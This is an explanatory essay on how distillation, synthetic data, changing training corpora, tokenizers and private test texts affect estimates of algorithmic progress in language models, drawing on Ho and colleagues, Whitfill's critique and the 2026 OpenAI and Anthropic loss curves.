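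The 3 percent is harder to confirm. Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT. They report using 8 graphics processors for about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours, and compare this with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that trained on 1,024 processors for a day. That ratio is 2.9 percent, so the 3 percent may be a comparison with RoBERTa rather than BERT.

Taken at face value, the figure still shows how much depends on the accounting. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up the compute for a student and its teacher. With the usual approximation of 2N operations per prediction, their formula becomes

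C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Let BERT's training cost 100 units and DistilBERT's 3. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and BERT 110 million, so the teacher's predictions add about 1.7 units, unless the 3 units already include them.

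| Compute counted | Units per student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 | 33 |
| Teacher's predictions added | 4.7 | 21 |
| Teacher's training added, one student | 104.7 | 0.96 |
| Teacher's training shared by 10 students | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Teacher's training shared by 100 students | 5.7 | 18 |

All five gains are somewhat too high because reaching 97 percent of BERT's score counts as a match. The third row matters most because it shows that a developer who wanted a single small model and had no teacher would have saved nothing.

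Busbridge and colleagues found the same in experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, a single student always ended with a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size and total compute. Distillation was worthwhile only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and even then ordinary training caught up when given enough compute.

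DistilBERT also took its initial weights directly from BERT's layers. Starting from random weights instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, while removing BERT's probabilities from the training objective lowered it by 3.0. DistilBERT used the same corpus as BERT, so by the usual definition this is a method gain, although the method requires a trained BERT.

### Whether the gain extends the frontier

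Ho argues that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not by itself make new ones possible. Suppose a developer's largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP nearly matches it. On a graph of performance against the student's compute, this looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency. But a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not match a 10²⁶ FLOP model, because the developer has no such model for it to learn from.

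This matters most for estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) puts that fall at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Distillation can raise this rate without making the best models improve any faster. It can also make growth in compute look like software progress. If a developer trains its largest model with more compute each year and distills it into a student of fixed size, the student may improve every year with no change in its own training compute or in the method.

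Ho's argument is weaker for rephrasing, where the facts come from the original page and the generator need not know more than the student. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rephrasing to train Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a language model rewrote long documents in segments, with earlier segments as context, and a further check compared each new version's meaning with the original. The team tested the approach on an early checkpoint of K2, using SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

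| Training text | Passes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8 |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4 |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9 |

The three runs processed roughly the same amount of text, so the improvement came from varied wording. The total compute behind it depends on the generator, which the team does not name. If the generator had as many active parameters (N) as K2, it would use 2N operations per token to read the original and another 2N to write the new version, compared with 6N for training. Ten rewrites would add about two thirds to the compute of the test run. One rewrite used ten times would add about 7 percent and give 70 percent of the improvement.

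This is good evidence that rephrasing can help a very large model absorb facts, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because the test covered only one kind of question and K2 still trailed the best closed models on some tasks. In software repair, for example, K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5. The K2 team also rephrased each of its other large knowledge corpora at most twice, and describes synthetic data for continued scaling as an open research problem.

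Training on checked answers is a clearer way to get past the generator's own level. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can recognize the correct solution. A developer who trains the model only on its correct attempts gives it better text than it usually writes. The developer doesn't need a stronger teacher, because the checker supplies the extra information about which attempts are correct.

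### How much synthetic text helps pretraining

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled study, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse, but a mixture with one third textbooks beat pure web text after about 20 billion tokens.

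The 5- to 10-fold figure is probably higher than the gain a well-run developer would see. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain from rephrasing came from cleaning that a filter could also have done. The main comparison of data budgets also kept the model at 1 billion parameters, but a developer with 5 or 10 times the compute would normally train a larger model instead of training a small one on more text.

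The best share of synthetic text varies between studies. Kang and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 30 percent for text rephrased in a clear, encyclopedic style. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the share from 10 to 90 percent in runs of 21 billion tokens and got the best benchmark scores at 60 to 80 percent. The average score peaked at 16.8, compared with 13.8 for web text alone. Measuring loss in one study and benchmark scores in the other may explain part of the difference, but the generators, prompts and web text differed too.

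Findings also differ on how the best share of synthetic text changes with model size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used synthesized documents without distillation from a stronger model. In training runs of about a trillion tokens, the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25 percent for a 6-billion-parameter one, but the experiment compared only three amounts, including none. Kang and colleagues found instead that larger models tended to tolerate less synthetic text.

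One of their experiments bears on whether synthetic text mainly passes on a stronger model's knowledge. They had Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrase the same pages, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator was better than text from the 3-billion one, but text from the 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one's and sometimes worse. If the gain came mostly from the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have helped most. The result is only suggestive, because Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher can be too strong for a small student to imitate well.

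None of this refutes the case for the Phi models, because Kang and colleagues measured loss on general text, which may not capture what a model learns from textbooks. The "Phi-4 Technical Report", on a later model in the series, argues that synthetic text particularly improves reasoning in long training runs, but acknowledges that it can leave a model knowing fewer facts and more likely to invent them.

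### Reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks with a way to score attempts, such as programming problems with automatic tests. The model tries the tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes this as a way for models to expand their own training data by exploring with rewards.

Environments are even harder to classify than synthetic text. Developers buy or build the tasks much as they would a dataset, and Ho counts this spending as a data cost. The tasks and the reinforcement-learning algorithm are complements, like Chinchilla's rule and the text needed to follow it. Generating the model's attempts at these tasks also takes compute. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training. Counting only the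 training would make the process look 4.3 times as efficient as it is.

### Rival rules for the same model

Different accounting rules give very different results for the mixture that Kang and colleagues tested. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion tokens, a third of them rephrased by a 7-billion-parameter generator, and matches a model trained on web text with 5 to 10 times the student's compute. Suppose also that the generator was trained on 1 trillion tokens and that rephrasing leaves each page about the same length.

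| Compute counted | FLOP per student | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10²⁰ | 5 to 10 |
| Writing the text added | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2 to 4 |
| Generator's training also added | 4.4 × 10²² | About 0.1 |
| Generator and text shared by 100 students | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3 to 6 |

Generating synthetic text takes a smaller share of total compute when the student is larger, because the generator's compute per token stays the same. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), further training the generator and producing the text took 26.7 percent of total compute for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 percent for a 1.1-billion-parameter student.

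As with filtering, the gain from synthetic data counts as data if training starts from the finished corpus and as method if it starts from the raw web. Ho's single total includes it either way. A forecast of the compute a follower will need can reasonably leave out the training of a generator that anyone can download, but a forecast for the frontier has to include any generator the developer must train first.

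The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so regulators have also had to decide what to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard, but need not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. The student in the table would be counted as using 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP if the rephrased text is private and 6 × 10²⁰ if the same text is public.

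The guidelines also exclude the training of a teacher used for distillation, but include the training of any existing parameters that a developer builds into the new model. DistilBERT illustrates the effect, though it is far too small for the law to matter. Because it started from BERT's layers, its total would include BERT's 100 units. A version that started from random values scored 3.7 points lower, and its total would be less than 5.

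## How changing corpora and test texts distort perplexity-based estimates

Ho and colleagues estimate that compute requirements halve about every eight months, from how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict three test texts. Perplexity on a fixed text can fall over the years because training methods improve. It can also fall because newer corpora resemble the test text more closely or contain copies of it, or because researchers prepare the text differently.

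### Matching training sets and web text

Penn Treebank's training and test sets consist of newspaper articles, while those of WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles. The two WikiText collections share the same test articles, but WikiText-103's training set is about 50 times as large as WikiText-2's.

Early researchers usually trained a model on the training set that came with the test. OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on web pages and tested it without any further training. They removed all Wikipedia pages from the corpus to avoid overlap with the tests. The table compares the perplexities of their smallest and largest models with the best earlier results, which came from models trained on the matching text:

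| Test text | Best earlier result | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

The largest GPT-2 did far better than earlier models on WikiText-2, whose training set has only about 2 million words, but it barely improved on the earlier result for WikiText-103. On One Billion Word, a much larger benchmark made of shuffled sentences, its perplexity was almost twice the earlier result.

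Differences in training text can make a newer model look worse in a historical estimate, as the smallest GPT-2 shows. *Language modeling*, a public list of results from NLP-progress, gives a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank for AWD-LSTM, a 2017 model with 24 million parameters. The smallest GPT-2 came out two years later, with almost five times as many parameters and thousands of times as much training text, yet it scored a worse 65.9. AWD-LSTM did better because it had trained on articles from the same collection as the test, not because training methods had become worse since 2017.

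The move from training sets that match the test text to general web text therefore makes progress look slower than it was. This effect may be larger than Ho and colleagues expect. They expect it to be minor because most of their models trained on a larger corpus first, but 127 of the 230 models in their analysis of the transformer were not transformers. Most of those 127 were recurrent networks, and researchers commonly trained such models only on the benchmark's own text. The formula has separate constants for each test text to account for differences in difficulty, but it has no term for how closely a training corpus matches the test text.

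### More encyclopedia articles in the mixture

A change in the data mixture can look like a better method. Suppose two developers use the same recipe to train 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The first corpus, from 2020, contains no encyclopedia articles. The second, from 2021, is one tenth encyclopedia articles and otherwise the same. If a token of ordinary web text is worth a tenth of an encyclopedia token for predicting encyclopedia articles, the first corpus is worth 2 billion encyclopedia tokens and the second 3.8 billion.

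Let the first model's loss on encyclopedia articles be 2.80, made up of 1.80 for E and 0.50 each for the size and data penalties, with both exponents at 0.3. Having 1.9 times as much relevant data shrinks the data penalty to 0.41, so the second model's loss is 2.71. With these exponents and the best split between parameters and tokens, the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.15). Lowering it from 1.00 to 0.912 on the first corpus would take (1.00/0.912)^(1/0.15), or about 1.8 times as much compute. The same calculation for forum posts, with the values of the two kinds of text reversed, gives a slight loss:

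| Test text | Loss, 2020 corpus | Loss, 2021 corpus | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 2.80 | 2.71 | 1.8 |
| Forum posts | 3.10 | 3.11 | 0.9 |

The recipes are identical, so the true gain from better methods is a factor of 1. But N and D are identical too, so a fit based on encyclopedia articles would count the factor of 1.8 as one year of algorithmic progress.

Changing the corpus can have a much larger effect in practice. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model using GPT-3's architecture, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a corpus of fixed size lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so the change of corpus would look like 3.7 years of progress, or a nearly 50-fold reduction in the compute needed.

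The direction of this bias depends on which models are compared. Many early models tested on WikiText were trained only on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 was trained on none, and many later corpora included a small share of it. Measuring from GPT-2 therefore exaggerates later progress, while measuring from a model trained only on WikiText understates it.

### Copies of the test text

A web crawl can also contain the test passages, since many sites copy Wikipedia articles. A model that has memorized a passage predicts it almost perfectly. If a model has memorized 5 percent of a test text, and its loss on that part is 0.3 instead of 3.0, its average loss falls from 3.0 to 2.87 and its perplexity from 20.1 to 17.5. That 13 percent drop is more than Ho and colleagues' estimate of a year's progress.

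Testing on held-out pages from the same crawl doesn't prevent overlap between training and test text. Lee and colleagues found that a sentence about wedding designs, copied many times in C4's training text, also appears 61 times in its validation text. Overlap makes progress look faster if later corpora contain more of the test text. It can also exaggerate the benefit of larger models, which generally memorize more. Ho and colleagues list several sources of inconsistency in their data, but they don't list copied test passages separately.

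### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how a tokenizer cuts the text. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the original text, which is the same for every tokenizer. (In English, a byte is usually one character.) If a passage of B bytes becomes T tokens with an average loss of L, then

bits per byte = (T × L) / (B × ln 2).

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. For an invented passage of 1,000 bytes:

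| | Model with short tokens | Model with long tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| Perplexity per token | 20.1 | 36.6 |
| Bits per byte | 1.08 | 1.04 |

The second model has the higher perplexity but predicts the passage better. Radford and colleagues applied the same idea to words. They summed GPT-2's log-probabilities over a test text and divided by the benchmark's original number of units, so that GPT-2's results could be compared with those of models that predicted whole words.

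Ho and colleagues had to rely mostly on the perplexities that papers reported. They cite one LSTM whose perplexity fell by about 30 percent when researchers changed its vocabulary from whole words to smaller pieces without changing its architecture. They expect a one-time change of this kind around the first GPT models, which would exaggerate progress.

Adding a term proportional to the logarithm of vocabulary size, to check the effect of tokenizers, hardly changed the estimated halving time, which was 8.0 months instead of 8.4. This is only partly reassuring, because most models tested on the same text had vocabularies of similar size, so the check could easily miss an effect. Typical sizes were 10,000 entries for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103.

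### Text preparation and context length

The benchmarks also alter their texts, for example by separating punctuation from words and replacing rare words with a placeholder. This puts a model trained on ordinary web pages at a disadvantage. The placeholder occurred only 26 times in GPT-2's 40 billion bytes of training text. Radford and colleagues reversed as many of the alterations as they could, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

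Text preparation probably also explains why the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 29.4 on WikiText-2 and 37.5 on WikiText-103, although the test articles are the same. The separate constants for each test can't fully absorb this difference because it varies by model. The largest GPT-2 scored 18.3 on WikiText-2 and 17.5 on WikiText-103.

Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, also affects perplexity-based estimates. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that longer contexts may have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60 percent as much as algorithmic progress did. Part of this gain came from better methods, since processing long passages efficiently required new techniques. But the same model can get a lower perplexity simply because an evaluator gives it longer passages.

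Evaluators usually split a long test text into overlapping windows and choose the stride, which is how far the window moves each time. A short stride gives each token more preceding text but takes more compute, so researchers tended to use longer strides for larger models. Some evaluators also let a model keep adapting to the test text during evaluation.

The table converts the approximate effects that Ho and colleagues report into years of progress, at 10 percent lower perplexity per year:

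| Change | Effect on perplexity | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pieces instead of whole words | −30% | 3.4 years |
| Reversing WikiText's alterations | −10% | 1.0 year |
| Adapting to the text during the test | Sometimes −10% | 1.0 year |
| Longer stride | +10% | −0.9 years |

Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation procedures can't have changed enough from one year to the next to explain a 10 percent annual fall, which is a good reason to think most of the decline is real. However, if every early model used whole words and altered text and every late model used neither, those two changes alone would account for more than 4 of the 11 years of measured progress. The true bias is smaller because the changes affected only some models, but it could still affect the estimated rate.

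### How fit varies from one text to another

Encyclopedia and newspaper articles are a small sample of the text language models process. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of English text and code, including 100 Reddit forums and a range of programming languages. They compared six 1-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe on different corpora.

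Magnusson and colleagues found that models trained only on text from Common Crawl fit many domains inconsistently. Cleaning rules are one possible cause. C4, for example, excludes every page containing a curly bracket, a symbol common in computer code, so it contains very little code. An average over all the test text would barely reflect this gap if code made up only a small part of it.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines how well a model that predicts one text will predict another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. For each training setup, they plotted the loss on one text against the loss on another and fitted the curve

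L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that the setup could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved it only slightly, even when the change was from a Llama transformer to Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table gives losses for a 417-million-parameter Llama model after training on about 8 billion tokens of each corpus. The Pile is a mixture of academic, web and other sources, and the last column is the loss on correct answers to MMLU questions.

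| Training corpus | The Pile | FineWeb-Edu | RefinedWeb | MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.74 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.77 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 5.33 |

Changing the corpus altered the loss on the Pile by as much as 1.30, compared with at most 0.13 for using Mamba instead of Llama. A researcher who tested only on RefinedWeb would conclude that the three corpora were nearly equal, although they led to very different losses on MMLU answers. This supports Byrnes's argument that perplexity on a fixed text can miss much of the benefit of better data.

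The curves describe how loss on one text relates to loss on another, but do not measure how much compute a model needs to reach either loss. A better architecture can greatly reduce that compute without changing the relationship between the losses, so these results do not show that data matters more than architecture for efficiency.

The finding suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of gain. If two recipes trained on the same corpus lie on the same curve, models with the same perplexity on one test text also have the same perplexity on the others, so the compute-equivalent gain is the same on every text. A gain that varies widely between texts therefore probably comes from the corpus. A gain that is similar on every text could come from either source, because a better corpus could improve results on all of them by about the same amount.

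Published models that used the same parameters to read and predict tokens departed from the curves, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not establish the cause. They also cite a training method that gradually adds layers to a model and changes how its perplexity relates to its accuracy on tasks. The models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters and at most 8.4 billion training tokens.

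### When quality and scale go together

A corpus's closeness to the test text is one of many differences between developers that the 2024 fit leaves out. Parker Whitfill's critique concerns what happens when such differences are related to the scale of training. In a simplified version that keeps only the data penalty, Whitfill writes the loss as

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε,

where ε is how far a developer's data and methods are above or below the average for the year. The published fit has no ε, and its rate of progress in the use of data is b/β.

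If developers with larger datasets also have better software, the estimate of β is too high and progress looks too slow. This could happen because a company that is good at collecting text is often good at training too, and because developers choose how much compute to spend after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If developers with better software have smaller datasets instead, the fit overstates progress. A company with much better methods, for example, might lead the market without a huge dataset and have little reason to collect one.

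Whitfill simulated the bias using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. The fit estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ in the simulation, which Whitfill chose without direct evidence.

The argument that progress is greatly overstated depends on β. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Using 0.37 in b/β makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower, so effective data would grow by about 10 percent a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons.

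One likely reason for the low exponents is that the 2024 fit sets E to zero. For example, if a loss of 3.00 consists of 1.80 from E, 0.50 from model size and 0.70 from data, and the true β is 0.3, doubling the data lowers the total loss by only 4.4 percent. A formula without E would then give an apparent exponent of about 0.06. Leaving out E shrinks b in much the same way, so the ratio b/β could still be roughly right. Ho and colleagues did not think E explained the low exponents, because a version that included it gave similar values. But their estimate of E in that version was also essentially zero, so the comparison could not test the explanation.

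Whitfill's equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole difference. Any selection that lowers the estimate of β raises the estimate of b by the same amount multiplied by the yearly growth of ln D. If datasets grew by 20 percent a year, lowering the estimate of β from 0.37 to 0.04 would add 0.06 to the estimate of b. The measured b is only 0.036, so its true value would have to be negative, meaning that methods and data were getting worse. The factor of nine is therefore probably too large, although a smaller overstatement is possible.

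Training sets that match the test text are a specific reason to expect some overstatement. Among models from the same year, some were trained on WikiText's own small training set, which was ideally suited to the test, while others were trained on far more web text that suited it less. This makes additional data look less useful than it is, which raises b/β. The move to web text also has a direct effect in the opposite direction, because it makes later models look worse. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

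In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks that requirements fall severalfold a year, because different estimation methods give similar answers and comparisons of individual models also show rapid gains. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train. Comparisons of individual models avoid some of the statistical assumptions, but they cannot separate algorithmic gains from data gains either.

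Whitfill suggests randomly assigning compute or algorithms in experiments. Another option is to find historical events that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their algorithms. For example, a delayed shipment of chips might force a company to use the same software to train a smaller model than it had planned.

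## Whether a fixed private test text removes the problem

A company can avoid several of these distortions by testing all its models on one text that it keeps private. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published results from such a test for 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development, though critics object that models can become more capable without any change in loss.

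### The OpenAI and Anthropic curves

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains is another name for loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. These are much lower than typical losses on prose because code is repetitive and follows strict rules.

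METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it. This means perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and 14 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown. Loss fell 7.1 times as fast after the break, but a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR has since given a range of 4 to 10, depending on the fit.

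The slower rate mostly reflects a single drop in loss, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and the break, which is about the size of that drop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years later. Starting the fit at GPT-4 could therefore make the earlier slope almost zero and the ratio far larger than seven.

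Anthropic published its own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

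### What a private text controls for

If every model is tested on the same text, nobody has to compare results on newspaper articles with results on encyclopedia articles, or guess how different researchers prepared them. Keeping the text private also prevents ordinary leakage, since a web crawl can't pick up pages that were never online. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training AI models, reports that OpenAI kept its internal code out of GPT-4.5's training mixture so that it could measure loss without contamination. Some leakage is still possible if the internal code includes passages from open-source programs.

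Even on a fixed text, loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, a model that predicted the whole text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. The switch could therefore have hidden progress during the flat years.

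The training corpus is a larger problem, because OpenAI could change it freely while the test stayed the same. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train with more focus on code, which would lower their loss on a code test even if their training had not become more efficient in general. Raschka writes that adjusting the share of code in the training mixture is one way developers may still find gains.

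The kind of code in the training corpus also matters, since machine-learning programs would help a model predict OpenAI's code more than the same amount of website code. If OpenAI's engineers wrote the sample in 2025, it probably uses libraries that did not exist when GPT-3.5 was trained, and later models would have an advantage simply because their training text is newer. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and a small sample covers fewer kinds of code, so the match between corpus and test can have a larger effect.

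### Why the curve cannot be divided among its causes

The scaling law shows how several causes can produce the same drop. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 on its developer's code, made up of 0.50 for E and 0.20 each for the size and data penalties, with both exponents at 0.3. A tenth of its corpus is code, and for this test a token of other text is worth a tenth of a token of code. The developer's next model has a loss of 0.85. Any of these changes would explain it:

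| Change | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times as much compute | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.85 |
| Method gain of 2.4 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.85 |
| Share of code raised from 10 to 44 percent | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.85 |
| Same share, but code four times as useful for the test | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 times the compute, method gain of 1.2, code share of 25 percent | 0.189 | 0.161 | 0.85 |

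The first row assumes that the developer increases parameters and tokens equally, and the second assumes that the better recipe makes both more effective to the same degree. Infinitely many other combinations of causes would fit the same drop. If the developer published N, D and the share of code, an outsider could estimate how much of the drop came from compute and how much from the data mixture. Separating the effect of a better recipe from that of more relevant code would still require experiments.

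The curve also doesn't show how large the improvement is in units of compute, because that depends on E, the lower limit of the loss. With the same exponents and the best split between parameters and tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute if E is 0.30, 21 times if E is 0.50 and 82 times if E is 0.60. The closer the loss is to E, the more compute each further reduction takes. Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures needed to estimate E for its code.

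Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. OpenAI made a fivefold efficiency gain between them if GPT-5.5 took a fifth as much compute to train, and no gain if it took the same amount. A graph of loss against date looks the same in both cases, and Raschka would like to see the same models' losses plotted against training compute.

### Explanations for the acceleration

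Broad measures of capability show no matching acceleration in early 2026. METR checked the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and an index of its own. METR would have expected both to accelerate similarly, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a December 5 research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as for reasoning before they answer. This skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between lower loss and this skill has varied over time across OpenAI's models. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its research notes get less review than its research reports.

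There is good evidence that benchmark scores can rise without a fall in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores with almost no change in loss.

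This explains the flat years better than it explains 2026. If loss began to fall several times faster and models kept improving at the old pace in how they use their output, the indices should have accelerated too. Perhaps that other kind of progress slowed just then, or perhaps the lower loss reflects a smaller gain in general ability than it appears to, as it would if OpenAI had trained on more code resembling its own. The loss series is compatible with both explanations.

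In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that publicly known events largely explain the break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. It could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the delayed research and used its accumulated compute for several successively larger runs. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months, so the timing is possible.

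The commenter calls this account the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is certainly true, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its report. Transformer's earlier article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the idea of a pause. It describes how companies turned to reasoning models, which for a time offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of larger pretraining runs.

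Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also supports this explanation. A change affecting the whole industry, such as AI systems speeding up research, should have produced a clear break at both companies. Anthropic's loss had kept falling during OpenAI's flat years, and its break is less clear. But Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so OpenAI's delays may not be the whole explanation.

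If the delayed-research account is right, 0.156 a year is partly a catch-up rate, and extending it into the future would be a mistake. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 took roughly three and a half years, an average of about 0.043 a year. That is twice the earlier rate but little more than a quarter of the recent one. The source of the gain would still be unknown, because two years of research can produce better datasets as well as better optimizers, and the larger runs also used more compute.

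### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so a lower loss at one company does not mean that it has the better model, because its test text may be more predictable. Differences in tokenizers and training mixtures also make the losses harder to compare. Mowshowitz therefore suggests that readers look first at how loss changes within one company's family of models.

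Even the slopes are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two companies each increase training compute tenfold, and the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.15) for both. If that part starts at 0.40 on one company's text and 0.80 on the other's, their losses fall by 0.12 and 0.23. The second curve is twice as steep, although the removable part shrank by the same factor for both. An independent evaluator could remove the difference in texts by testing both companies' base models on the same private sample and reporting bits per byte, but the mixture problem would remain.

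### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Models with downloadable weights allow this kind of common test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models' log-perplexity on text newer than any of their training data, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted

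ECI = a + b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date),

where a, b and c are constants. The value of c shows how much newer models improve when their base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at fixed loss was about 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent).

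That 52 percent can't be credited to data or methods alone, because reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining can both raise the score at a given loss, and each depends on both methods and data. Lower loss can itself come from compute, a better recipe or a better corpus. The estimate does show that loss curves don't capture a large part of recent progress, at least for open-weight models, though Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones. OpenAI gained 22 points at roughly constant loss in about a year between GPT-4o and o3, but that step introduced reasoning, which all of Ivanov's models already had.

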